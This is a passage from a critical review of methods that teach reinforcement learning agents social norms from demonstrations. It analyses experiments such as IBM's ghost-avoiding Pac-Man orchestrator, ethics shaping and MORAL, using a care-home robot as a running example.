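A single weight per norm is also too crude if the nurse would speed for a stroke but not for a sprained wrist. *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2020) lets the importance of each norm vary with the context, meaning facts that affect which norms apply but that the agent doesn't control. The method learns a separate reward function for each norm and trains a neural network to give each norm a share of the total weight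 based on the state and the context.

They tested it on 500 generated demonstrations per task, with no human demonstrators. In one task, a robot waiter crosses a 15-by-15 room to the kitchen. It has to serve the nearest guest who wants something and avoid the guests who don't. In the other, a supply car follows a faster marathon runner. It should reach the runner at a supply point if the runner stops for a break of four time steps, and stay away otherwise.

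With one guest or one supply point, the new method and three existing versions of inverse reinforcement learning all learned to help when needed, but two of the older methods never learned to leave the runner alone. With five supply points, the researchers compared their method with only the fastest older one, because the others took too long. The older method helped the runner less often than the new one, even though both learned from the same 500 demonstrations.

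Separating context from state also saves a lot of computation. With ten guests who each either want something or don't, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 contexts, and combining them with 225 positions gives 230,400 states. Guo and colleagues' method solves 11 problems of 225 states each, one for the kitchen and one per guest. Its running time grew linearly with the number of guests, while the older methods' running time grew exponentially.

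The saving depends on the assumption that the agent's actions don't affect the context. A care-home robot would often violate this assumption, for example by giving a snack to a resident, who then stops wanting one. The robot could still react to such changes as they happened, but it couldn't plan for them.

### Trading a norm against a goal

The nurse may also have to weigh a norm against an ordinary goal, such as getting home before midnight. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, learn a penalty for each kind of breach. They assume that the learner already knows the task reward, and they subtract the penalties from it. The learner raises the penalty on a square if paths simulated under the current penalties cross it more often than the demonstrator does. It does the same for types of move and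 colors of square. In the experiments, an ordinary straight step loses 4 points and a breach loses 50, so taking up to 12 extra steps to avoid one breach gives a higher score. The penalties are in the same units as the task reward, so a designer can easily check them.

All the demonstrations in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* came from a simulated agent that followed the best policy for the true penalties. The researchers measured how often the learner found constraints that didn't exist and how far its paths diverged from the demonstrator's. Both measures fell as the learner saw more demonstrations, and at the best detection threshold it almost never found a false constraint. The score leaves out missed constraints because the demonstrations may contain no information about squares the agent had no reason to approach. That is a fair way to score the method, but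 a robot could still be sent to one of those squares and violate a constraint it hadn't learned.

The same work tests whether penalties carry over to a new layout. The researchers trained an agent on 50 demonstrations in one grid, then moved the start, the goal, the colored squares and the forbidden squares and gave it 50 more demonstrations. Across 50 such grids, agents that kept the old penalties learned faster and earned more reward than agents that started from scratch.

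Glazier and colleagues use multi-alternative decision field theory, a psychological model of deliberation, to imitate how people trade a goal against a constraint. Noothigattu and colleagues' agent follows either its reward policy or its norm policy at each step, whereas Glazier and colleagues' agent considers both before it acts. At each moment of deliberation, it attends to either the goal or the constraints, with probabilities set by their weights. It compares the actions on that criterion alone and adds the result to a running preference for each action. It finally takes the action it prefers most.

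The deliberation model can reproduce the compromise effect, people's tendency to choose a middle option, even where a weighted average of policies cannot. Suppose a policy based only on speed gives the nurse's three options probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and a policy based only on the limit gives them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Any weighted average of the two leaves the middle option at 1/3 and at least one of the others at 1/3 or more, so the middle option is never more likely than both of the others.

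In 100 random grids, the deliberating agent took shorter paths, broke fewer constraints and incurred lower penalties than an agent that used the weighted average. Its paths were also closer to the demonstrator's. Part of this advantage probably comes from how the two agents select actions rather than from human-like deliberation. Even when all the weight is on one policy and there is nothing to trade off, the deliberating agent always takes that policy's best action, while the averaging agent picks actions at random in proportion to their probabilities. Because the demonstrator was an optimal program, a close match to it is poor evidence that the agent decides as people do. Glazier and colleagues planned experiments with people as a next step.

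### Norms that depend on the past

The memory objection that Kasenberg and colleagues raised with their consent rule also applies to learned penalties. Suppose a robot has a resident's book on its tray. The robot should return the book if she lent it, but put it on the common room shelf if she donated it. The tray looks the same either way, so a reward based only on the present state can't make the robot return the book in one case and shelve it in the other.

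Some norms of consistency raise the same problem. Suppose the robot may call two roommates by their first names or by their surnames, as long as it treats both alike. If a reward makes both habits optimal, then either form of address is equally good with each roommate, so using one's first name and the other's surname is also optimal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives an exclusive-or task of this kind as an example of a task that no reward over states and actions can express.

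The obvious solution is to give the robot a memory. A reward machine does this with a small set of states that change when certain events happen. For the book, "nothing owed" becomes "book owed" when the robot borrows it, and changes back when the robot returns it. The designer can then penalize the robot for shelving the book while it is owed. As *RM-VLM* (2026) explains, a reward that depends on history becomes an ordinary reward once the state includes the machine's state.

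Kasenberg and colleagues expected this reply. They argue that a designer who knows what the robot should remember practically knows the norm. They also point out that a robot that stored its whole history would never be in the same state twice, so it couldn't learn from repetition. The robot could instead work out what to remember while learning the reward, but they say their own norm inference does exactly this, since it converts each formula into a machine that stores the relevant history.

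Both sides therefore end up with a memory and a cost function, and differ only on who chooses the memory and whether people can read it. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), early work assumed that the designer supplied the reward machine, while later methods learn it. A robot that only watches people has a harder job than an agent that receives rewards as it learns, because the robot has to infer both the memory and the reward from behavior.

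Scheutz and Little (2025), in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, learn explicit obligations instead. If every demonstrator takes the same action in a state, their learner marks that action as obligatory. If demonstrators differ, it marks each of their actions as permitted. It treats all other actions as forbidden, then learns the task using only the actions that remain.

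They tested this in a simulated supermarket, with a trained reinforcement learning agent as the demonstrator. For the task of fetching a basket, the learner found a single obligatory action in 278 of the 349 positions where it had to choose. It completed the task nearly every time from the start, while an unconstrained agent needed about 1,500 practice episodes to do well.

To learn higher-level obligations, the learner compared two complete shopping trips, found the places that both had visited, and noted what changed from one shared place to the next. It inferred that a shopper must get a basket, put something in it, pay, and leave, in that order. A norm such as "return what you borrowed" requires this kind of rule, and the robot can cite the rule to explain its actions.

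The method's weakness is that shared behavior isn't always normative. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) objects that it assumes no demonstrator ever breaks a norm and may mistake a convenient action for a required one. Most of the 278 obligations probably just reflect the demonstrator's usual route to the baskets, and stores don't require visitors to buy anything. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligatory" action may simply be the best one.

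They also argue that reward learners can't represent a conflict between norms, only the action the learner chooses. But their own rule also hides conflicts. If one nurse speeds to the hospital and another doesn't, the learner marks both actions as permitted and doesn't record that each breaks a norm. To explain why it broke a norm, the robot needs both explicit norms and weights like Kasenberg and Scheutz's.

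### Whether an agent should copy the weights

Emergencies are good evidence of how people weigh norms because they force people to choose between them. A driver with a healthy passenger loses almost nothing by obeying the speed limit, so we learn little from the trip about how much the limit matters to him. People's choices when both options have a downside may also be more sincere than their survey answers.

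But pressure both reveals decisions and distorts them. Glazier and colleagues note that people use shortcuts that are subject to bias and noise. Suppose the nurse believes that speeding on the main road saves four minutes when it saves two. He will speed whenever h is greater than s. A learner that uses the true figure will infer that h is more than twice s, and will treat his error about the time saved as strong concern for the patient.

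The nurse's choices may also give too little weight to people outside the van, because he can see the resident but not a pedestrian who might step into the road. Recording more nurses wouldn't correct this, since they would all have the same view.

Even the compromise effect is sometimes worth copying. If the nurse doesn't know whether h should be 0.5 or 0.9, speeding only on the main road is at most 1 worse than the best option, while keeping to the limit could be 1.8 worse and speeding all the way 3 worse. A middle course is sensible under that kind of doubt, but much less so if the nurse chooses it only because a more reckless option makes it look moderate.

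Which weights to use depends on what the agent is for. Glazier and colleagues want agents that can mirror human decisions and also point out where people could decide better. A system that predicts what the nurse will do should keep his biases. For a self-driving van, his weights should be a first estimate, corrected for what he got wrong about the road and used only if people with time to think, including those who live along the route, accept the trade-off.

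## Switching between a reward policy and a norm policy

Instead of weighing a norm against a goal in one cost function, a designer can train one policy for the goal and another for the norm, and have a third program choose which one acts at each step. A care-home robot built this way would follow the goal policy in an empty hallway, delivering snacks as fast as possible, and switch to the norm policy near the snack line.

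Noothigattu and colleagues built such an agent for the video game Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze and earns 10 points for each of 97 dots and 500 more for eating them all. The player loses 1 point with each step and 500 if caught by a ghost, which ends the game. Two capsules each make the ghosts "scared" for 40 frames, during which the ghosts move at half speed and the player can eat them for 200 points each. The researchers added a norm against eating ghosts, which the agent had to learn from recorded games.

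### Training the two policies

The researchers trained the reward policy on the ordinary game score with Q-learning. This method estimates the total future reward of each action, here as a weighted sum of features such as the distance to the nearest dot. After each step, it compares that estimate with the reward received plus the best estimate for the next state, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Over 100 games, the reward policy averaged 1,675.86 points, and its best game scored 2,144. The highest possible score is 2,170: 970 for the dots, 500 for winning and 800 for ghosts, minus one point for each of at least 100 steps.

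To learn the norm, the researchers collected 100 demonstrations of play that avoids eating ghosts and applied Abbeel and Ng's algorithm to them. The learned reward was a weighted sum of dots eaten (0.00284), winning (0.05507), ghosts eaten (−0.97059) and losing (−0.23434). The researchers then scaled these weights so that their absolute values added up to about 1,210, the total for the game's own reward. As a check, they also ran the algorithm on 100 games played by the reward policy. The table shows both sets of learned weights on that scale.

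| Event | Game's reward | Learned from the reward policy's games | Learned from the ghost-avoiding games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eating a dot | +10 | +2 | +3 |
| Winning | +500 | +122 | +53 |
| Eating a ghost | +200 | +249 | −930 |
| Losing | −500 | −837 | −224 |

The check recovered the right signs but not the right proportions. A win is worth two and a half ghosts in the game, but only half a ghost in the learned reward. Noothigattu and colleagues regard the two rewards as almost equivalent because they lead to nearly the same play, as different weights did in the snack line.

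Finally, the researchers trained the norm policy by reinforcement learning on the reward in the last column. Over 100 games, it averaged 1,268.52 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game, or about three in total. The highest possible score without eating ghosts is 1,370. Training on a reward allowed the policy to practice in situations that the demonstrations never covered, which behavioral cloning would not have allowed.

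The norm policy plays well, but there are reasons not to use it all the time. Demonstrators may be poor at the task. Noothigattu and colleagues also argue that an agent may mix the policies better than people would, and that demonstrations may be too dangerous or expensive to collect everywhere. These are good reasons in general, but Pac-Man hardly tests them, because the demonstrator was good at the game and no mixture that avoids ghosts could beat the norm policy's average by more than about 100 points.

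### How the orchestrator chooses

The orchestrator, the program that chooses between the two policies, is a contextual bandit. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and learns from the resulting rewards which to prefer. A contextual bandit also uses information about the current situation, called the context. Here the arms are the two policies, and the context consists of a constant and Pac-Man's distance from the nearest scared ghost.

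At each step of training, the orchestrator does the following.

1. It predicts a payoff for each policy as a constant plus a multiple of the distance. It keeps a probability distribution over these two numbers and draws them at random from it, so it still sometimes tries a policy whose payoff is uncertain.
2. It lets the policy with the higher predicted payoff choose the action.
3. It computes a training signal from the result and updates its estimates for the policy it used.

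The training signal is

λ × (r_C + γV_C(s′)) + (1 − λ) × (r_R + γV_R(s′)).

Here r_R is the game's reward for the step, r_C is the learned norm reward, and γ is the discount factor, as before. V_R(s′) is the expected total game reward from the next state s′ if the reward policy plays from then on, and V_C(s′) is the expected total norm reward if the norm policy does. At λ = 0, the orchestrator should always use the reward policy, and at λ = 1 it should always use the norm policy.

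Ordinary bandits learn only from immediate payoffs, which would not work here. Eating a capsule, for example, earns nothing by itself but makes 200-point ghosts available a few steps later. The two V terms account for such delayed effects, but each assumes that its own policy will control every later step, which cannot be true of both. When the reward policy goes for a capsule, V_R includes points for ghosts that the orchestrator may later prevent it from eating.

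At moderate values of λ above the point where the agent stops eating ghosts, it learned to start each game with the reward policy, switch to the norm policy as soon as it ate a capsule, and switch back when the ghosts were no longer scared. This is sensible because the agent can break the norm only while a ghost is scared, so it has no reason to use the norm policy at other times.

This requires the agent to choose a policy again at every step. Noothigattu and colleagues mention an earlier system by Laroche and Féraud that selects one policy for a whole episode. In Pac-Man, such a system would have to play the whole game either greedily or cautiously.

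The switching is less impressive as a discovery because the researchers deliberately made the distance to the nearest scared ghost the only changing fact in the context, in order to demonstrate the switching. If a care-home designer gave a robot only the distance to the nearest queue, the robot would behave similarly neatly at the snack line but would not switch for a group watching television.

### Why the agent changes all at once

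The researchers trained the orchestrator for 100 games at each value of λ and tested it on 100 more. The agent ate many ghosts at values of λ up to 0.215 and almost none above 0.22.

We can get a rough idea of where this change should happen by looking at a single step. Eating a ghost earns 200 points of game reward and costs 930 points of norm reward, so it breaks even when

200 × (1 − λ) = 930 × λ,

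which gives λ = 200 / 1,130, or about 0.18. For comparison, at λ = 0.4, a value that the researchers used in a video of the agent, eating a ghost is worth 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 930 = −252.

The observed threshold is somewhat higher than 0.18. For the calculation to match it, eating a ghost would have to add about 260 points of game reward instead of 200, or subtract about 720 points of norm reward instead of 930. The V terms can make differences of this size. An eaten ghost goes back to the center of the maze, which may make the rest of the game safer. Losing instead of winning lowers the game reward by 1,000 points and the norm reward by about 277. If eating a ghost reduced the chance of losing by 5 or 6 percentage points, the break-even would rise to between 0.21 and 0.22, ignoring the discount.

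Future value can also lower the threshold. V_R is calculated as if the reward policy takes over on the next step, so the agent may still eat a ghost that it leaves alone now. If that would succeed 90 percent of the time, leaving the ghost now loses only 20 points, and the break-even for that step falls to 20 / 950, or about 0.02. The orchestrator also has to average over every situation with the same distance to a scared ghost, whether eating it is safe or risky. The single-step calculation therefore explains roughly where the threshold lies, but not its exact value.

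The change is abrupt probably because the gain and the penalty are nearly the same for every ghost. Eating one earns 200 points and carries a penalty of 930, so all the ghosts stop being worth eating at about the same value of λ. Breaches in a care home vary more. A robot might save two seconds by cutting in front of one resident and a minute by cutting in front of another, so raising λ would eliminate breaches gradually, starting with those that save the least time.

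The threshold also depends on how the researchers scaled the learned reward. Doubling all the norm weights would lower the single-step break-even from 0.18 to about 0.10, and halving them would raise it to 0.30. Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't fix the scale of a reward, because multiplying the reward by any positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. A designer therefore can't justify λ = 0.3 by saying that the norm deserves 30 percent of the weight.

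In practice, a designer would find λ as the researchers did, by trying several values and counting breaches of the norm, which they measured in ghosts. If the norm is unwritten and the designer learned about it only from the demonstrations, there may be no list of what counts as a breach. People could still review the robot's behavior at each setting and say which one they find acceptable.

### Combining goals in the data, the reward or the policy

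Noothigattu and colleagues describe three stages at which a designer could combine the task with the norm.

| Stage | What the designer does |
| --- | --- |
| Data | Generates games with the reward policy, mixes them with the norm demonstrations, infers one reward from the mixture and trains a policy on it |
| Reward | Infers a norm reward from the demonstrations, adds it to the game's reward and trains one policy on the sum |
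| Policy | Trains a policy on each reward and chooses between them while the agent acts |

All three need something like λ to set the balance. The researchers chose the policy stage for interpretability, because they could see which policy was acting at every moment and, with a simple orchestrator, why it had been chosen. They did not claim it performs better or report a comparison with the other two.

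Mixing the data seems the least promising option. If players eat four ghosts in half of the games and none in the other half, a method that matches averages will aim for two ghosts per game, which neither kind of player does. Mixing also removes the distinction between games played by people following a norm and games played by a program that ignored it.

The choice between the reward and policy stages is less clear-cut. The orchestrator's training signal is already a weighted sum of the two rewards and their future values, so it makes much the same trade-off as an agent trained on a combined reward, but it can only pick an action that one of its two policies proposes. If the care-home robot's reward policy proposes cutting through the group watching television, and its norm policy proposes waiting until the program ends, the robot will never take the longer route behind the sofa, because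 neither policy proposes it. An agent trained on a combined reward, which the next section covers, could learn to take that route.

Switching can also undo the progress made under each policy. If one policy steers a robot to the left of a table and the other steers it to the right, a robot that switches every second may go back and forth in front of the table. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest more sophisticated ways to mix policies as future work, and Glazier and colleagues later built one such method, a deliberating agent.

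The policy stage provides the benefit the researchers wanted, but the benefit is modest. If a resident complains that the robot pushed past her, an engineer could check a log to see whether the reward policy was in control, and so know where to look. If the norm policy was in control, the engineer couldn't tell from the log which of the ward's many norms it was following. The researchers acknowledge that the policies themselves may not be interpretable.

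### Who played the demonstration games

Some press accounts claimed that people played the ghost-avoiding games. Fudzilla's *IBM turns Pac Man vegan* (2018), which relied on an article in Fast Company, described data from games in which humans avoided the ghosts. Dice's *How Pac-Man Might Make Artificial Intelligence Even Smarter* referred to "human-controlled gaming sessions."

The researchers trained a program to act as the demonstrator, using the game's reward with an extra penalty of 1,000 points for each ghost eaten. To imitate human error, they made it take a random action on 3 percent of steps. They say they would have preferred demonstrations from people.

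The version of this work in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development* probably did not use human players either. The same team's conference paper, *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019), describes itself as an extended abstract of the journal article. It gives the same scores and learned weights, and explains that the team generated the demonstrations synthetically "for the sake of simplicity."

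The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a strong penalty that the researchers had put into the demonstrator, but not that it can learn a norm from people. Random actions are a poor imitation of human mistakes because they are no more likely when a breach is tempting. A person trying not to eat ghosts would probably slip most often when a ghost was close and worth 200 points. Inverse reinforcement learning could infer a weaker norm from these slips.

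The choice of features made the task easier too. The researchers used the four events that determine the game's reward, one of which happens to be the number of ghosts eaten, so the algorithm only had to learn the sign and size of that feature's weight. Without it, the algorithm would have had to explain why ghosts were avoided in terms of dots, wins and losses, and the norm policy would have had no direct reason to leave scared ghosts alone. The researchers suggest using neural networks to learn constraints without hand-picked features.

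They also suggest learning λ from demonstrations and using information about who gave each one, since real users would disagree about what the norm requires. The Pac-Man experiment had one norm and one demonstrator. If some nurses treated a resident's doorway as private and others walked straight in, the current method would fit a single reward to all of them, which would cause the same problems as pooling data from pedestrians in Strasbourg and Nagoya.

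### Whether the resulting behavior is moral

In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) argue that nothing in the method justifies calling the agent's behavior moral, although the conference paper's title refers to teaching "ethical values." Metanormative theory is the part of philosophy that studies what moral, legal, prudential and other standards have in common.

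They start with an agent that maximizes its own reward. If this reward represents the agent's self-interest, a step with positive reward is good for the agent, and an action is right for it, in the self-interested sense, if it belongs to the best policy. They argue that using moral terms in the same way requires a separate reward function that represents morality. An action could then be right by one standard and wrong by the other, as when a lie is profitable.

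Noothigattu and colleagues' agent has no such function. The reward behind its norm policy penalizes eating ghosts but also gives points for eating dots and winning, so Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that it represents neither morality nor self-interest. They acknowledge that the researchers never explicitly call the norm policy ethical, but think the researchers imply it.

The blend exists, but it is smaller than their account suggests. They print the weight on winning as 0.5507, but the original figure is 0.05507. With the correct weight, the penalty for a ghost is almost 18 times the reward for a win. The reward is also a sum of four terms, so anyone who wants only the norm can delete the other three.

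A pure norm reward would not produce a policy that could run the agent, because an agent rewarded only for not eating ghosts could stand still until one caught it. Points for dots and wins give the norm policy an incentive to keep playing, so the norm reward must include some of them if the orchestrator is to give that policy full control. A pure norm reward works better as a penalty on the task reward or as a filter on actions.

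The blend causes more trouble when the demonstrators have goals that the designer doesn't want the robot to share. If nurses take the hallway with the windows because they like the view, the learned reward will favor that hallway, and raising λ will make the robot take it more often. The robot would then treat a personal preference as part of the norm. The criticism therefore applies to λ as well as to the word "moral," because λ may not measure how much weight the norm gets.

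Learning the constraint separately could help with this. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) alternates between finding the best policy under the current constraint and adjusting the constraint to permit the expert's behavior while ruling out policies that earn more reward. But a separately learned constraint may not represent a norm either. One step of the proof uses a constraint proportional to the reward, which in effect forbids the agent from earning more than the expert. Although this constraint is used only for the proof, it shows that a constraint can account for a demonstrator's restraint without identifying the reason for it.

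Knoks and Slavkovik's own examples point to a limit of their criterion. They credit "Cake or Death," a thought experiment by Abel and colleagues, with including a "true ethical utility function." In it, an agent does not know whether it should bake people a cake or kill them, and in one of the two possible cases the function gives 3 points for killing three people. Knoks and Slavkovik call the underlying moral theory very odd, yet the example meets their requirement for using moral terms, while Pac-Man does not. The criterion concerns how a designer organizes the rewards, so it can't be used to judge whether the moral reward is any good. Knoks and Slavkovik also say that the criterion should not be decisive.

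Knoks and Slavkovik also describe another use of the word "moral". Researchers who study norms in groups of software agents often stipulate that certain rules are moral, then call behavior moral insofar as it follows them. By that standard, the norm policy complied almost perfectly, eating about three ghosts in 100 games. Knoks and Slavkovik set this approach aside because they doubt that it reflects how philosophers understand morality.

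Compliance is a sensible measure of how well an agent has learned a group's norms, and a designer can measure it without settling what morality is. The Pac-Man agent could accurately be called "norm-compliant". Calling it "ethical" also suggests that the norm deserves to be followed, and Kim, Hooker and Donaldson object to that step from "is" to "ought".

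## Building the norm into the reward or the choice of action

A designer can train a single policy for both the task and the norm, rather than switching between two policies, usually by adding a learned norm term to the task reward. A designer can also leave the reward unchanged and, when the agent chooses an action, block those that break the norm or make them less likely.

### Penalties and blocks

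Suppose the robot loses 5 points each time it pushes into the snack line. If pushing in gains 3 points of task reward, the robot ends up 2 points worse off, so it waits. If pushing in gains 8 points, the robot ends up 3 points better off, so it pushes in. A block removes pushing in from the robot's options, so the robot waits in both cases.

But a block can leave the robot stuck. If residents are chatting across the full width of the hallway and the robot may not pass through a group, it has to wait until they leave. With the penalty, it would pass through whenever doing so gained more than 5 points.

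A penalty of 10 would also deter the breach worth 8, and a large enough penalty works much like a block. To choose a safe penalty, the designer has to know the most the robot could gain from a breach. Before using a block, they have to know that the robot will always have an acceptable action left.

### Rewarding what most people do

*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2018) adds a norm term to the reward. Wu and Lin assume that most human behavior is ethical, whatever people are trying to achieve. The designer of a shopping robot can therefore use recordings of people walking around any shopping district, which cost less to collect than recordings of people doing the robot's exact task. The people should have varied goals, so that the robot doesn't learn a shared goal as a norm.

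Their method, called ethics shaping, adjusts the reward in four steps.

1. It estimates from the recordings how likely people are to take each action in each situation.
2. It compares these probabilities with the agent's own.
3. If the agent is more likely than people to take an action that people almost never take, the action earns a penalty.
4. If the agent is less likely than people to take an action that people strongly favor, the action earns a bonus.

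The size of the penalty or bonus is a constant times the KL divergence between the agent's action probabilities and people's. Suppose people push into the snack line 1 percent of the time and wait otherwise. With a constant of 1, the penalty for pushing in is 3.8 when the agent does it 90 percent of the time, 1.6 at 50 percent and 0.14 at 10 percent. Because the penalty shrinks as the agent pushes in less often, the agent may start doing it more again if it still saves time.

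Step 1 also exaggerates majorities. The formula assumes that each situation has only one correct action and treats each recording as a vote for it. At the confidence level that Wu and Lin used, each extra vote for an action multiplies the odds that it is correct by 19. If six of ten residents step right in the hallway and four step left, the formula gives a 99.7 percent probability that stepping right is correct. The robot could then lose points for doing what 40 percent of residents do.

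Wu and Lin tested the method in three simulated scenarios. Programs that followed ethical rules, with some randomness, stood in for people.

In the first scenario, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 room to fetch milk. It gets 20 points for the step that reaches the milk and loses 1 point for each earlier step, so all 48,620 of the shortest routes earn the same reward. Five of the 16 babies in the room are crying. The robot comforts a crying baby by moving onto its square but hurts a quiet one by doing so. The simulated people avoided quiet babies and comforted crying ones next to them, each with a probability of 95 percent. The agent with ethics shaping hurt fewer babies and comforted more than an ordinary agent, and it learned to reach the milk about as quickly. It also comforted more babies than the simulated people, who reacted only to babies next to them. Reinforcement learning carried the value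 of each bonus back to earlier steps, so the agent could plan a route that reached several crying babies.

The other two scenarios involve driving. In one, the task reward penalizes collisions and slightly favors driving straight, but does not account for injured cats on the road. Ethics shaping greatly reduced the number of cats hit without significantly changing collisions or task reward. In the other, the car rescues elderly people with dementia by driving through their positions. The agent with ethics shaping rescued many more of them but earned a slightly lower task reward.

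These results show that the agent can learn norms that the demonstrators nearly always follow and use them in planning. They don't test the assumption that most behavior is ethical, because the researchers built that assumption into the simulated people. On a stretch of freeway where 60 percent of drivers go 15 mph over the limit, ethics shaping could give the agent a bonus for speeding.

Wu and Lin also claim that their method handles temporally complex norms, which Kasenberg and colleagues think inverse reinforcement learning handles poorly. The method keeps a running list of recent behavior so that the agent forgets norms people have dropped. This helps when a norm changes, but it would not help a robot remember whether a patient has consented to care.

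### Learning the norm reward with a neural network

Ethics shaping needs enough recordings of each situation to count actions, which is impractical for a robot with a camera. *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Peschl, 2021) replaces the counts with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains two neural networks against each other. One, the discriminator, estimates the probability that an action came from the demonstrations rather than the agent. The other is the agent's policy, which receives more reward when its actions look more like the demonstrations.

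The discriminator has the form

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π),

where π is the agent's probability of taking the action and f is the learned norm reward. Suppose demonstrators wait in line 95 percent of the time and push in 5 percent of the time, while the agent does each half the time. For this single choice, the best discriminator sets exp(f) to 0.95 for waiting and 0.05 for pushing in. D is then 0.66 for waiting and 0.09 for pushing in. The agent's reward is f − log π, which is 0.64 for waiting and −2.30 for pushing in. Once the agent behaves like the demonstrators, D is one half for both actions, because the discriminator can no longer tell them apart.

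Peschl's agent maximizes

λ × (f − log π) + (1 − λ) × task reward.

Peschl tested the method in a simulated burning warehouse. The agent receives the task reward for staying on one square, which could represent fighting the fire or calling for help. Lost workers move around the building, and the agent can rescue them by moving onto their squares within 100 steps. It learned the norm from 10 demonstrations in which the demonstrator mostly headed for workers and ignored the reward square. Peschl calls these human demonstrations but does not say who produced them. With λ at 0.1, the agent rescued workers and also spent time on its square.

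The norm in the warehouse example is hard to enforce by blocking single actions, because an agent abandons a worker by doing other things for many steps, each of which may be harmless. Rewarding rescues lets the agent plan for them.

### Asking people which trade-off they want

A single λ is not enough when demonstrators care about different things. In *MORAL*, Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) learn a separate reward for each demonstrator and then ask someone which behavior they prefer.

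1. The method learns one norm reward per demonstrator by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. It divides each by the total that an imitation of that demonstrator earns, so that a reward doesn't dominate just because its numbers are larger.
2. It adds the task reward to the list and starts with equal belief in every set of nonnegative weights up to a fixed total size.
3. It trains the agent for a while on the weighted sum, using the average of the weights it currently believes in.
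4. It shows someone two recorded episodes and asks which is better, choosing a pair whose answer should rule out as many weights as possible.
5. It updates its belief in the weights and returns to step 3.

The update assumes that people prefer an episode with a probability proportional to the exponential of its weighted reward. Suppose a care-home robot assigns equal probability to a nurse weighting deliveries at 0.75 and courtesy at 0.25, or the reverse. Episode A scores 4 for deliveries and 1 for courtesy, and episode B scores 2 and 3. If deliveries matter more to her, A is worth 3.25 and B 2.25, so she would choose B 27 percent of the time. If courtesy matters more, A is worth 1.75 and B 2.75, so she would choose B 73 percent of the time. After she chooses B once, the probability that courtesy matters more rises from 50 to 73 percent, and after three such choices it reaches 95 percent.

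In the experiments, a trained program gave the demonstrations and a fixed formula answered the questions. The first environment was a 6-by-6 grid with six lost people and a fire extinguisher, which the agent was rewarded for operating. The answers favored saving more people, then spending more time on the fire. After 25 questions, the MORAL agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 of 75 steps on the fire. An agent that learned its entire reward from 1,000 such questions saved 5.62 people but spent only 12 steps on the fire. MORAL had an advantage because it also had the demonstrations and the task reward.

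The second environment was a 16-by-16 grid with packages to deliver, people to help, dirty tiles to clean and vases to avoid. One demonstrator helped people, the other cleaned, and both avoided the vases. The researchers varied how much the answers favored delivering, helping and cleaning, and most of the resulting agents closely matched the requested balance. Agents that put more weight on deliveries also broke more vases, because breaking vases did not affect the delivery reward.

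Peschl and colleagues then removed the delivery reward and gave answers that always favored breaking more vases, but the agent still learned to break fewer. Both learned rewards discouraged breaking vases, so no weighted sum of them with nonnegative weights could encourage it. This protects against malicious or careless answers, but only for norms that every learned reward contains.

Real people would give less consistent answers. Making 10 percent of the answers random sharply worsened the match with the requested balance, although further noise did less damage. Even with 30 percent random answers, carefully chosen questions worked slightly better than randomly chosen questions with perfect answers.

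### Rating actions from stories

Some researchers don't use demonstrations at all. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) use a classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which Goofus behaves badly and Gallant behaves well. The classifier learns what the comic's writers approved of rather than what people did, which is closer to an injunctive norm, though only for the Western society the comic was written for.

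The researchers compared changing the reward with changing the choice of action. Two of their agents multiply the task reward by the classifier's rating of the action. A third agent learns from the task reward alone but multiplies its score for each available action by that action's rating before choosing one.

The researchers tested the agents in three text-based worlds. In one, a superhero can stop a bank robbery by a short violent route or a longer peaceful one. The agents with a changed reward almost always took the peaceful route, while the agent that reweighted its actions took it more than half the time. In another, a post office clerk stamps forms and loses the reward for one form each time they help someone. Here only the agent that reweighted its actions helped much, and it earned about 40 percent of the highest task reward they observed.

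Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the norm reward was too small to make up for the lost forms. A simpler explanation is that their formulas multiply the task reward by the norm rating. Helping a customer earns no task reward, so the product is zero whatever the rating. Adding the norm reward instead would avoid this problem, so the experiment is weak evidence against norm rewards in general. When an agent reweights its actions, multiplication can also make a well-rated action less likely, because a good rating makes a negative score more negative.

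The classifier also gave strange ratings outside the comic. Its input is a short description of each action, written by online workers. On average, it rated descriptions of the act of annoying teammates as more normative than not, and descriptions of walking south as less normative than not. In the superhero world, one set of descriptions led the agent to mix good and bad actions, while the other two sets led it to prefer the good ones.

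### Steering a trained agent

In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) steer an agent without retraining it by changing only its final choice of action. They used ten games from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text-based games with labels for harmful choices such as killing, stealing and deception. They trained their classifiers on these labels, not on observed human behavior.

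At each step, the agent combines two sets of action probabilities:

π = (1 − α) × reward policy + α × classifier.

The classifier gives a lower probability to actions that probably involve the chosen kind of harm. Unlike blocking those actions, this always leaves the agent with an action to take. But the classifier can't rule out any action while α is below 1. If the agent would steal with a probability of 0.9 under the reward policy, it still steals with a probability of at least 0.45 under the combined policy at α = 0.5.

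The table shows points as a percentage of the total available, and violations relative to an agent that acts at random. The killing column for the steered agents comes from agents steered specifically against killing.

| Agent | Points | All violations | Killing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for reward only | 29.7 | 162 | 162 |
| Same, steered with α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 101 |
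| Same, steered with α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 50 |
| Penalized for harm during training | 27.7 | 106 | 102 |

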